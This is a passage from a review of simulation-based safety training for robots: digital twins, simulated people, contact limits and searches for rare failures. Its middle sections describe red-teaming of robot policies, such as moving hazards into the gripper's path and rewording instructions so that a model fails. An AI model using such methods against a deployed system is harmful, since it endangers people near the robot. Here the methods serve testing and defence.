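A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra then writes a control program to use instead of a trained policy. It develops the program first with exact object positions, then with camera images alone, and finally with random changes to the objects' positions, the camera and the arm's movements. The agent completed 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation and 8 of those 10 on real robots. The abstract's 80% success rate covers only those 10 tasks, and the rate across all 18 was 44%. Li and colleagues report no trial without the reconstructed scene, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reconstruction helped. A separate check on the robot blocks any movement that exceeds a limit or leaves a permitted area. The check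 may well prevent accidents, but it would do so with or without a simulated copy of the room.

### One accurate copy or many varied scenes

In *Splat2Act*, the best preparation for the office was more practice in the same office, but for the conference room it was practice in all 101 spaces. Each room had only 35 to 40 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Specialising in the wrong room clearly hurt performance. A policy trained on public objects in the office succeeded there 40% of the time, but only 15% of the time after further training in the conference room. The policy that did best in the office succeeded in only 22% to 33% of attempts at two tables in an unfamiliar laboratory.

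Ranawaka and colleagues try to get both benefits by generating variants of the copied scene, which they call digital cousins. A cousin might have a differently shaped mug or a drawer in another place, but it keeps the features that matter to the task. In a marker-storing task, a policy trained only in the exact copy never succeeded in new layouts, while one trained with varied layouts succeeded 16% of the time. Varied objects helped more, raising success with unfamiliar pots on a real robot by 50 percentage points. The abstract presents the gains from varied objects, layouts and tasks as real-world results, but in the main text the gains from varied tasks come from simulation.

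More training in a single simulated place can also make a robot perform worse in the real one. In a preliminary test, *SceneAgent* (2026) trained π0.5 on demonstrations from a reconstructed laboratory, and success on the real robot dropped sharply beyond 40 demonstrations. The paper interprets this as overfitting, where the policy learned details of the copy that didn't match the real room.

For hazards, the best approach is probably to train the robot broadly first, then in a simulated copy of the home, and to keep moving the dangerous objects around in that copy. The robot gains from knowing exactly where the worktop ends because the worktop stays in place, but a laptop's position changes from day to day.

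A copy can also be used to test a robot, but a good average can hide wrong predictions about individual scenes. Ranawaka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates, averaged over seven tasks. *SceneRig* (2026) compared individual outcomes by running π0.5 in 50 real scenes and then in a reconstruction of each. SimFoundry's reconstructions matched the real outcome in 24 of the 50 scenes, which is no better than tossing a coin, and SceneRig's matched in 36. This comparison comes from a rival of SimFoundry, but SceneRig's own copies also made many wrong predictions. The robot succeeded 33 times in reality and 33 times in those copies, yet 14 individual outcomes differed. Some mismatch is unavoidable because real runs vary too. Still, a safety team that wants to know which kitchen arrangement leads to a spill needs the individual outcomes to match.

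### When people move things

A scan becomes outdated as soon as someone moves a chair. *SyncTwin* (2026) tracks objects with cameras while the robot works and updates the simulated copy, so that planning software can steer the robot around them in their current positions. These updates don't change a policy that was already trained on an earlier version of the copy.

Retraining after each change would be slow. Ye and colleagues used 504 demonstrations to adapt a policy to the office. At their average rate, generating that many takes more than eight hours on a single graphics processor, before any training starts. That could be reasonable after a kitchen renovation but not after everyday changes. To handle those, the policy has to have learned from varied arrangements and to look at the room as it is now.

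### Factories

A factory should be easier to copy than a home. Machines are bolted down, design drawings give their dimensions, and the control system often records which ones are running or hot, so the team doesn't have to infer these hazards from a picture. Many factories already have a digital twin for monitoring production. A twin used to train a robot also needs collision shapes, realistic contact and a way to reset after each simulated accident. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) envisions a closed loop in which these twins generate large amounts of experience and tests on real robots check whether it transfers.

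*CoEnv* (2026) built a simulated copy of a workcell, a station where several robot arms work together. Realistic images mattered less to the project than correct dimensions, exact information about every object, and the ability to reset the simulation. It assigns physical properties by category, so two cartons of the same type would behave alike even if one were full and the other empty. For safety training, a team would need to measure the cartons' weights or vary them. A scan of the machines also leaves out the people who walk through a working factory.

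### Caution after training in a copy

None of these projects measured whether training in a copied home or factory made a robot more careful around hazards, and no one seems to have published such a measurement. The projects' success rates measure only whether the robot completed its task. *Splat2Act*, for example, counts a real attempt as successful if the robot picks up the target and ends the run, even if it knocks over other objects.

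Ahmed and Begum (*TAIL-Safe*, 2026) come closer, because they used a simulated copy to collect failures. They built it from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They then ran an existing policy in the copy, with the objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres or turned by up to 30 degrees and with noise added to the policy's movements. About 40% of roughly 500 rollouts per task failed. They used these rollouts to train a monitor that predicts when a movement will lead to failure and corrects it.

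On a real arm under similar disturbances, the policy alone succeeded in roughly 20% to 25% of trials. With the monitor, it succeeded in all 50 trials of each of two tasks, without further training on real data. That is strong transfer, but the paper uses "safe" to mean that the task will succeed. The monitor learned to avoid missing a piece of candy, and nothing in the scene could hurt anyone. The simulated copy also didn't model contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

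*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) comes closest to teaching a robot about danger. The researchers trained an arm in a digital twin to reach a goal past a small obstacle, then replaced the obstacle with a larger one, which the old policy hit. After more training in the twin, where the policy received the arm's shortest distance to the obstacle, a video shows the real arm going around the larger one. This shows that a robot can learn to avoid a specific new obstacle in a digital twin and then avoid it in reality. However, only repeated trials would show how reliably it does so, and a block on a table is a much simpler hazard than a hot pan.

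## Simulating the people around the robot

A scan of a kitchen doesn't include the people who cook in it, so a robot that trains in the empty copy learns nothing about sharing the room. A person is harder to simulate than a laptop because a laptop stays put when the robot approaches. A person may step back, stop to see what the robot will do, or wrongly assume it has seen them and reach across its path. A toddler, an adult in a hurry and someone with a walking frame would react differently to the same swing of the robot's arm.

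### Five ways to put a person in the scene

Researchers use five main methods, and many platforms combine them.

| Method | How the person moves | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted path | Along a fixed route or to a timed script | Different policies can face exactly the same person | The person doesn't adapt to the robot |
| Force-based crowd model | A formula pulls them to a goal and pushes them away from obstacles | People slow down and walk around each other, at little computing cost | A walking outline has no arms to reach with |
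| Replayed motion capture | The simulator plays back recorded movements | Posture, gait and reach look human | The recorded person wasn't reacting to this robot |
| Learned or language-model-driven avatar | A model chooses or generates the behaviour | Behaviour varies and can respond to the robot | It may be too cooperative or physically impossible |
| Live person controlling an avatar | Through a keyboard, a mouse or a virtual-reality headset | The decisions are human | It is slow, and nobody fears being hit |

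The navigation project *SocialNav* (2025) uses the first method. Its animated pedestrians walk or run along their own routes without cooperating, so the robot has to do all the adapting.

In its simplest form, a force-based model computes each person's acceleration like this:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + the sum of pushes from everything nearby

push = A × e^(−gap / B)

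The constant τ is roughly the time a person takes to get back to their preferred speed, A is the strength of the push at contact, and B sets how quickly the push fades with distance. With invented values of A = 3 metres per second squared and B = 0.3 metres, a robot 90 centimetres away gives a person a push of 0.15 metres per second squared, which hardly changes their path. At 30 centimetres the push is 1.1 metres per second squared, and they swerve. If the researcher leaves the robot out of the sum of pushes, the simulated people walk as though it weren't there.

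Generated human movement needs checking. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,000 interactions between a person and a robot arm, and only 786 passed its checks for problems such as bodies sinking into objects. Good generated movement can still be enough for some tasks. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) trained one handover policy on synthetic hand movements and another on recorded ones, then asked eight people to tell the two policies apart. Four of them were right for at most six of ten objects, which is close to chance.

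*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 users simulated by language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more uniformly, cooperated more and pushed back less when something went wrong. The tasks were conversations, but an avatar with the same habits would step out of a robot's way too readily.

### People who always yield and people who never do

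Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying the glass when a resident starts to cross its path. In an invented reward scheme, delivering the glass at once earns 10, waiting for the person to pass and then delivering earns 8, and hitting the person costs 50. If the person yields with probability p, carrying on earns on average

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

Carrying on therefore beats waiting only if p is above about 0.97. In a simulator where people always yield, p is 1, and the policy learns to keep moving. If real residents yield nine times out of ten, that robot hits someone in one crossing out of ten. Carrying on then earns only 4 on average, so the robot should wait.

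If simulated people never yield, the policy learns to always wait, which works in simulation because the person walks on. But a real resident may politely stop to let the robot through. Each then waits for the other, and the robot never delivers the water.

When training mixes both kinds of people, the simulated people need to give visible signs of which kind they are before a collision, such as slowing down, turning their head or stretching out an arm. If the two kinds look the same until the moment of collision, the policy can only learn the response that works best on average.

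Some researchers train robots among simulated people who never yield. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the pedestrians can see the robot during testing but not during training, so that it learns to take full responsibility for avoiding them. Training this way is a sensible default for safety, but people who ignore the robot are not necessarily the hardest to deal with. The navigation system in *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) did consistently better among pedestrians who ignored it, perhaps because they are easier to predict.

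Navigation models also have trouble with pedestrians who suddenly pause. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), human operators steering the robot correctly waited in 81.8% of such pauses, while the models typically gave up on their target or kept moving into the person's space.

In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated people affects a comparison between robots. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash 600 synthetic personal profiles and asked how each person would react to a robot in eight situations. A fixed formula turned the answers into settings such as walking speed, preferred distance, reaction delay and willingness to yield. The researchers then ran three hand-written navigation strategies through the same encounters with different groups of these people.

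One test put everybody in 202 of the profiles under a deadline and changed nothing else. This reversed which of two strategies delayed pedestrians less on average in 22.4% of comparisons, but reversed which one got the robot to its goal sooner in only 8.6%. A team that tests only with unhurried people could therefore choose the strategy that delays hurried people more.

The most polite strategy, which pulled aside early and waited, had the worst safety record. It hit pedestrians in 5.4% of runs and ran out of time in 13.0%, compared with 2.6% and 7.0% for a strategy that reacted late. These percentages don't predict accident rates, because the simulated people are not calibrated against real ones.

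### From Habitat 3.0 to people who interrupt

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first fast simulators to put humanlike avatars and robots together in furnished homes. Each avatar has a jointed skeleton, which the simulator uses to detect collisions, and a skin that only affects its appearance. It walks by repeating one recorded stride and picks things up by blending stored reaching poses. These shortcuts reduce the computation each avatar needs, so the simulator runs a robot and an avatar at about 1,190 frames per second on one graphics processor, compared with 1,345 for two robots.

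In one task, a robot had to find an avatar and follow it at a distance of one to two metres. The avatar walked the shortest route between random points. The trained policy found the avatar in 97% of episodes, but 51% of episodes ended in a collision with it. A hand-written controller with a map of the house had a similar collision rate of 52%.

In another task, the robot and a partner had to move two objects to new places. A policy trained with a single simulated partner succeeded 98.5% of the time with that partner, but 50.9% of the time across a group of ten partners, most of them new to it. Policies trained with a few different scripted partners reached about 70% with the same group.

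Puig and colleagues then had 30 people control the avatar by keyboard and mouse. The person and robot finished the task in every episode, even when the robot used the policy that had earlier succeeded in only 50.9% of episodes. People worked out what the robot was trying to do, changed their own plans or moved out of its way. The robot still collided with their avatars in 12% to 13% of episodes.

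A person who compensates for the robot's mistakes hides them from the success rate, which is a problem for safety testing. The people in the study were also watching a screen, so they had no reason to flinch. Puig and colleagues report that the policies ranked in the same order with simulated and live partners. But they tested only two trained policies with live partners, and the difference in completion time wasn't statistically significant.

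In later platforms, the simulated person does more. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) sets up 37 table-top tasks in which an avatar shows the robot what is needed, does part of the job, gets in the way by holding or inspecting an object, or works nearby on something else. The avatar's movements come from motion capture, and a script triggers them while the robot is working. For example, an interruption can start when the gripper gets close to an object, but the avatar doesn't adapt after that.

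To check that the tasks were possible, the researchers wrote two controllers that knew the exact position of every object. The one that also knew what the person was doing succeeded in 99% of episodes and never touched them. The other succeeded in 48% and collided with the person in 30%, so knowing exactly where the objects are is not enough to keep people safe.

| Policy | Success | Collided with the person | Share of time within 10 cm |
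|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the person's actions | 99% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Controller that doesn't | 48% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| π0, a VLA | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| ACT, an imitation-learning policy | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| SmolVLA, a smaller VLA | 6% | 21.4% | 9.3% |

Of the three learned policies, the one with the highest success rate collided twice as often as ACT. ACT may have collided less partly because it did less, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA had the most collisions despite having the lowest success rate.

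HRIBench found a similar weakness in handling interruptions. The best policies succeeded in about half of the tasks where a person gave cues or worked alongside the robot, but in only 10% of those where a person intruded. The intruder follows a fixed schedule whatever the robot does, so even this test doesn't cover people who notice the arm coming and pull back.

### Moving from simulated people to real ones

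Zhou and colleagues tested transfer on a real robot arm emptying a bin, with 30 trials in each setting. All the policies were trained only in simulation. Without a person, the robot succeeded in 12 trials. When a person did part of the job, a policy trained without simulated people succeeded in 4 trials, and a policy trained with them succeeded in 10. When the person interrupted by handling the object, both policies failed every time.

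The improvement from 4 to 10 is encouraging, but chance could explain it. The researchers also didn't measure how close the real arm came to the person, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the robot became more careful.

Liu and colleagues combined simulated and real data. A small arm trained on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. After training with simulated interactions as well, it succeeded in 13. This gain, too, was in finishing tasks with people.

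Two other projects directly compared robots' success around simulated and real people. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to fetch a bottle that a simulated partner had put down. It succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated trials and in 7 of 10 with a real person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulation-trained robots that touch people. Its AI agents turn a written request, such as "scratch a person's right forearm", into a simulated room, a body in a suitable pose, and a robot movement. Policies trained only on these simulated scenes washed the backs and legs and scratched the forearms of 12 real participants. They completed about 80% of the task, compared with about 90% in simulation. That is good transfer for a task that depends on contact, but the completion rate doesn't measure how hard the robot pressed.

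### How hard a robot may touch a person

Industrial safety standards provide a starting point for setting a penalty for contact. The current standard is ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers industrial robots installed for a particular job. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the identical British edition, it incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. ANSI still sells the older document in its *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package. The new standard puts its contact limits in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance rather than requirements.

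IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that the limits distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a worktop. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that can move away. Force limits matter most when a broad surface like the robot's arm hits someone, and pressure limits matter most for sharp edges.

A simulator could turn these limits into a cost in four steps:

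1. It identifies which part of the body the robot is touching.
2. It checks whether a wall, a worktop or another part of the robot stops that body part from moving away, and picks the matching limits.
3. It computes the force, and divides it by the contact area to get the pressure.
4. It compares both with their limits:

load = the larger of (force / force limit) and (pressure / pressure limit)

cost = max(0, load − 1)

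Suppose a trapped hand tolerates 100 newtons of force and 150 newtons per square centimetre of pressure (both limits are invented). The bare edge of a gripper presses on it with 80 newtons over 0.4 square centimetres. The force is within its limit, but the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, so the load is 1.33 and the cost is 0.33. A padded gripper that spreads the same force over 4 square centimetres has a load of 0.8 and a cost of zero. Because simulated contact forces are often wrong, a team should start penalizing contact well below the limit, for instance at a load of 0.5.

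Habitat 3.0 and HARP-Bench would need extra physics for this. The avatar's skin in Habitat 3.0 doesn't affect collisions, and HARP-Bench measures the distance to the avatar's body and counts any touch as a failure. DamageSim computes forces, but its settings don't cover people.

The standard also has a method for calculating how far a robot must stay from a person to be able to stop in time, which depends on speed. Suppose a hand moves towards the robot at 1 metre per second and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the hand travels 40 centimetres and the arm travels 8, so the robot has to react when the hand is at least 48 centimetres away. HARP-Bench's fixed 10-centimetre threshold would be much too short here, and Zhou and colleagues state that it doesn't establish compliance with any standard. But a robot that always kept 48 centimetres away could never hand anyone a glass,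 so for close work the training signal needs limits on contact as well as on distance.

### Children and frail people

The industrial limits don't cover homes. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots, healthcare, and any workplace open to the public or to people who aren't working adults. A team that copied the limits into a household simulator would be applying guidance for factory workers to toddlers and frail older people, who need lower limits that this standard doesn't provide.

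The simulated bodies have similar gaps. Habitat 3.0 stores four male, four female and four neutral body shapes, with no separate group for children. Some of HARP-Bench's movements come from professional actors. PopNavShift includes 45 profiles with mobility needs and limits their walking speed, but it represents every pedestrian as a disc, so a wheelchair or a walking frame takes up no extra space. GenPHRI generates varied bodies, but only sitting or lying down, so it leaves out unsteady people on their feet, who are the most likely to fall when a robot brushes past.

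An adult avatar shrunk to a child's height still walks and makes decisions like an adult. Adding sudden changes of direction, slower reactions and grabbing at the gripper makes the simulation more realistic, but the team has to guess how often people behave this way. Recordings of real people would replace these guesses, but the most useful ones would show a robot startling a child or an unsteady adult, which researchers could not responsibly stage.

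## Searching for the rare situations in which the robot fails

A robot learns less from random scenes as it improves, because it already handles most of them. Suppose the kitchen robot now spills water on the laptop once in 10,000 rollouts. Its engineers want to measure that rate and find spills for the policy to learn from, but running random kitchens is a slow way to do either.

### How many rollouts a rare spill takes

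The engineers estimate the rate by dividing the number of spills by the number of rollouts. After k spills, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√k, so they need about 100 spills to bring it down to 10%. If the robot spills once in 10,000 rollouts, that takes about a million rollouts. Even then, the estimate is off by more than 10% about one time in three.

Importance sampling cuts this number by testing dangerous scenes more often than they occur in ordinary use, then correcting for the difference with a weight:

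weight = probability of the scene in ordinary use / probability of the scene in the test

estimated rate = sum of the weights of all rollouts with a spill / number of rollouts

In an invented example, the laptop stands right beside the robot's path in 1 of 50 ordinary kitchens, and the glass is full to the brim in 1 of 20. Both are true in 1 of 1,000. The robot spills on the laptop in a tenth of those kitchens and in no others, so it does so in 1 of 10,000 ordinary kitchens.

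The engineers now build a test in which each condition holds half the time, so both hold in a quarter of the scenes. Each of those scenes has a weight of 0.001 / 0.25 = 0.004. Of 4,000 rollouts, about 1,000 have both conditions and about 100 end in a spill. The estimate is 100 × 0.004 / 4,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. It is about as precise as before and takes 250 times fewer rollouts.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that the method requires the test to include every kind of scene in which a failure can happen. If the engineers leave out half-full glasses, they will never learn about spills from them. Including a kind of scene too rarely can also distort the estimate. In the example, a kitchen with neither condition has a weight of about 3.7, so a single unexpected spill there would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to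 about 1 in 1,000.

When a test oversamples hazardous scenes more heavily, the weights can run into the thousands. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the scenes from ordinary use. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this kind of mixture to bound its weights when certifying rare failure rates.

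Engineers rarely know in advance which conditions matter. The cross-entropy method finds out by repeated sampling. In the same kitchen it would work like this:

1. It draws 1,000 scenes from ordinary use. About 20 have a laptop beside the path, 50 have a full glass and one has both. Probably none ends in a spill.
2. It ranks the scenes by how close the water came to the laptop and keeps the worst 50. Say these are the 20 scenes with a nearby laptop and 30 others with a full glass.
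3. It uses the shares among those 50 as its new probabilities. A nearby laptop now has a probability of 20/50 = 40%, and a full glass 31/50 = 62%.
4. It draws another 1,000 scenes. About 248 have both conditions, and about 25 end in a spill.

The engineers can then compute weights from the new probabilities and get the same estimate of 1 in 10,000. The ranking in step 2 needs a graded measure of danger, because with a yes/no spill label all 1,000 scenes in the first round would probably have tied at zero.

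### Adversaries that act while the robot moves

Both methods above set up the scene before the robot starts. Adaptive stress testing also changes things during the rollout. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a near-collision for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The learner controls the surroundings, not the system under test. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal formally:

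maximise P(sequence of events) subject to the sequence ending in a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows how to reward an adversary for finding likely failures. A simulated car approaches a crossing, and the adversary controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. At every step the adversary loses points, and it loses more for more unusual disturbances. A collision ends the run with no further penalty. If time runs out without a collision, the adversary loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between car and pedestrian. This gives the best score to a collision that follows from fairly ordinary events. In the kitchen, an adversary controlling a resident's arm would score higher for a spill after a normal reach than for one after a wild lunge.

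When Corso and colleagues ran the standard version of the search, most of the collisions it found were not the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by. They then counted a collision only if the car had broken published driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most of these collisions, the car broke the rules in over a quarter of the time steps. In one, the car failed to stop because of sensor noise, a problem an engineer can fix. Because the search kept finding the same kind of collision, they also gave extra reward for collisions unlike the earlier ones.

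Household robots have no equally clear rules about fault, so a team would have to write some. For example, the team could blame the robot if its arm is still moving towards a hand that is within the arm's stopping distance.

Lee also describes a version that searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. Comparing a policy before and after safety training this way could reveal accidents that the training introduced.

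### Searches against robot arms

*RedVLA* searches for a position of one dangerous or fragile object that makes the robot break a chosen safety rule. It first records where the arm travels and grasps in the harmless scene and puts the object in one of those places. Then it runs the policy and moves the object a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or, for a hazard the robot might pick up, towards the point where the gripper closed. If the new position makes objects overlap or the scene collapse, the program halves the step. It keeps running the policy and moving the object until the robot breaks the rule, for at most ten rounds.

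In simulation, the search produced the intended violation in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs against six VLAs. Violations that happen in a single moment were the easiest to trigger, at over 95% on average, and violations of rules about the order of events were the hardest, at 66.1%. These figures come from scenes chosen because the robot fails in them, so they aren't accident rates. *RedVLA* doesn't compute the weights needed to convert them to failure rates in ordinary use.

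More capable models broke the rules more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of the harmless tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but its violation rate was 90.5%, up from 64.9%. One likely reason is that a more capable model more reliably moves the arm to where the search has put the hazard.

The search can also cover object shape, as in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A vision-language model picks points on an object's surface that seem likely to matter, and a program shifts those points and deforms the rest smoothly. It tests each new shape in simulation, keeps the ones with the lowest success rate and varies them further, much as the cross-entropy method keeps its worst scenes. On 22 household objects, the search cut grasping success by 76.3% on average. Random shifts of the same points cut it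 by 65.1%, so most of the drop didn't require a guided search.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, had earlier searched for wordings of instructions that make a robot fail. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and had it write instructions for a task the robot could do. They then added the instructions the robot failed to carry out to the prompt as examples for the next round. One policy succeeded on 90% of a benchmark's own instructions and 53% of the generated ones. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can dropped from 76% to 30.8% using only first-round instructions.

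Asking the robot to be careful didn't reliably help. OpenVLA succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". Karnik and colleagues also show two episodes in which a harmless instruction, such as to turn a blue object by ten degrees, led a policy to push things off the table.

### Testing Gemini Robotics inside a video model

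The searches above need a 3D model of every object. Google DeepMind has tried to do without one. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used anomaly detection, which measures how unusual an edited picture of the scene looks to the policy, to predict how much worse the policy would do there. It never simulated the robot's movements. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, simulated whole episodes with the video model Veo 2. Their method has five steps:

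1. They trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings, so that its predictions follow the robot's commands, as in SafeDojo.
2. They generated pairs of a tabletop image and a request to a two-armed robot.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded unsuitable pairs.
4. A second version of Veo 2 took the overhead image and generated the views of the robot's other three cameras.
5. The policy and the video model took turns for eight seconds, and people judged the resulting videos.

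In step 3, each pair of image and request had to pass three tests. The scene had to contain a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass. Working out the safe action had to require both the image and the request. The situation also had to be ambiguous, for example because the request fitted several objects or drop-off points, the object needed a particular grip, or a person was in the workspace. These tests removed cases like a request to pour bleach on an electronic device, which a text filter can reject before the robot moves.

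The researchers report several unsafe behaviours in the strongest policy. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a human hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the physical robot did the same things.

This is good evidence that such predictions can come true, but there is little of it. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios the researchers generated, how many survived the filter, or how often the policy behaved unsafely in either the video or the real trials. The check with props can expose false alarms, but it can't reveal accidents that the video model failed to predict. To find those, the team would have to rebuild some of the scenes in which the video showed safe behaviour.

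The paper's larger validation measured ordinary task success in more than 1,600 real trials. The video model accurately ranked eight versions of the policy across five tasks. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most reduce the best policy's success, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. Its predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. The trials didn't measure harm, so they can't show that the model ranks policies correctly by safety.

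Contact with small objects remains a weak point, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere beside the gripper. The eight-second limit also excludes slow accidents, such as oil heating in a pan.

### Putting failures back into training

Once a search has found failures, a team can replay them by storing their starting conditions and adding them to the training scenes. It can also show the rare scenes often but reduce their weight to match their real frequency. Or it can use a curriculum, for example by moving the laptop a little closer to the path whenever the policy handles most of the current scenes.

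In the simplest version, Goel and colleagues took a policy that plugs in a connector, found two plug shapes it handled badly, and trained a separate copy on each shape together with the original plug. They then 3D-printed the shapes and ran 40 real trials on each.

| Plug | Before retraining, simulated | Before retraining, real | After retraining, simulated | After retraining, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
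| First found shape | 25.0% | 22.5% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Second found shape | 45.0% | 55.0% | 93.8% | 82.5% |

Both the failures and the repairs transferred closely from simulation to the real world, without any real training data. The retrained policies also inserted the original plug in 85% and 95% of real trials, compared with 90% before retraining. But Goel and colleagues tested each policy only on the shape it had practised, so the results don't show how it would handle a different unusual plug.

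He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, built a full loop around reweighting. They run the current policy and train a small network to predict which scenes will end in failure. They then collect new training scenes mostly where the predicted risk is high, with a small share spread over all scenes. They train a copy of the policy, the specialist, on these scenes, using importance weights to set how often each one appears. When the finished robot runs, a gate puts the specialist in control if the predicted risk is high and otherwise keeps the original policy in control. The table shows how often the robots failed at their tasks.

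| Test | Original policy | More training on random scenes | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on uneven ground, simulated | 0.0358% | 0.0357% | 0.0147% |
| Arm disturbed by pushes, simulated | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO table-top tasks, simulated | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin two-armed tasks, simulated | 14.40% | 20.70% | 13.30% |
| Moving a banana, real arm | 11.15% | 18.05% | 3.72% |

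The search was useful for the four-legged robot because the robot already failed so rarely that training on more random scenes did not help. The comparison somewhat favors the full method, which had six rounds of training while the random version had three. After three rounds, the full method had reached a failure rate of 0.0248%, and much of the later drop came from adjusting the gate. Confirming the final rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 680,000 rollouts, so He and colleagues estimated it with importance weights.

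They also weighted the real trials with the banana, which made those results less precise. When a few trials carry most of the weight, the rest add little information. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights. It was 12.4 for the 50 banana trials, so the drop from 11.15% to 3.72% is equivalent to about one fewer failure in a dozen trials.

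These two studies show that the failures found can be used to make a robot more competent, but not that the robot becomes more careful. Dropping a banana or jamming a plug hurts nobody, and a robot could learn to avoid both and still swing its arm past somebody's face.

*RedVLA* comes closer, though it didn't retrain the policy. It used the unsafe rollouts it found, along with safe ones, to train a guard that reads π0's internal activity and stops the robot when the risk looks high. In simulation, the guard lowered the rate of violations from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks. Success in harmless scenes fell by only about four percentage points, so the guard was mostly reacting to the hazard and not stopping the robot at random. On two new tasks, violations fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, but success in harmless scenes fell by ten points.

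None of these projects trained a policy on accidents and then tested whether it kept its distance from hazards in new scenes and behaved normally when the hazards were removed. Such a test should also repeat the search for failures from scratch, because a retrained policy may handle every failure already collected and still spill when the laptop moves five centimetres to the left.

### Simulator errors, impossible scenes and timid robots

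A search for failures also favours situations that trigger bugs in the simulator. If two objects overlap slightly at the start, the physics engine may fling them apart, and the search will count a spill that the robot didn't cause. *RedVLA* screens out overlapping objects, and the number of rejected positions rose sharply when its steps grew beyond five centimetres. This check misses subtler errors. Goel and colleagues caution that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that failures may not transfer for every task. Printing the plugs settled whether the failures transferred for those shapes. An easier first check is to rerun each failure with a shorter simulation step or in a second simulator and discard any that disappear.

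Scenes with no safe solution are a bigger problem here than in random generation because the search keeps making the scene harder. The collisions that weren't the car's fault are one example. *RedVLA* checks that the task is still possible after it first places the hazard, and argues that moving one object afterwards leaves the original solution open. That is plausible, but not certain if the object ends up close to the target. In one group of its scenes, none of the six models finished the task. *RedVLA* attributes such failures to the models reaching for the hazard instead of the target. A recorded safe run in each scene would confirm this.

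Training on too many dangerous scenes can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose the kitchen robot is about to pass a nearby laptop and can't see how full the glass is. Waiting for someone to move the laptop loses 2 points, and a spill loses 100. In ordinary use, 1 glass in 20 is full and a tenth of those spill, so carrying on loses 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 points on average, and the robot should carry on. In the importance-sampling test from the start of this section, half the glasses are full. Carrying on then loses 5 points on average, so a policy trained on those scenes without importance weights learns to wait every time. A team that wants the robot to wait anyway should raise the penalty for a spill, so that the choice is deliberate and others can check it.

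Weights can correct the proportions of the scenes in a collection, but they can't add ordinary scenes that the search never included. He and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a toy classification task. A network trained on a wide variety of exceptions and little variety in ordinary cases classified 77.2% of unfamiliar exceptions correctly, but only 70.8% of ordinary cases. A network trained on the opposite mix got 45.4% of the exceptions and 92.4% of the ordinary cases right.

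Their robots showed a milder version of this problem. The specialist used alone failed more often than the original policy, at 2.13% against 1.87% on LIBERO and 16.30% against 14.40% on RoboTwin. Only the specialist combined with the original policy and the gate did better than the original policy. In both cases the gate used exact object positions from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

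## Training for the errors of simulated physics

A search for failures can find only accidents that the simulator can produce. If a simulated glass grips the worktop better than a real one, the kitchen robot can pass every test in simulation and still knock the real glass over. Engineers can correct some of these errors by fitting the simulator to recorded motion. They can't remove all of them, so they also need training methods that keep the robot safe when the simulator is wrong.

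### Where simulated physics departs from reality

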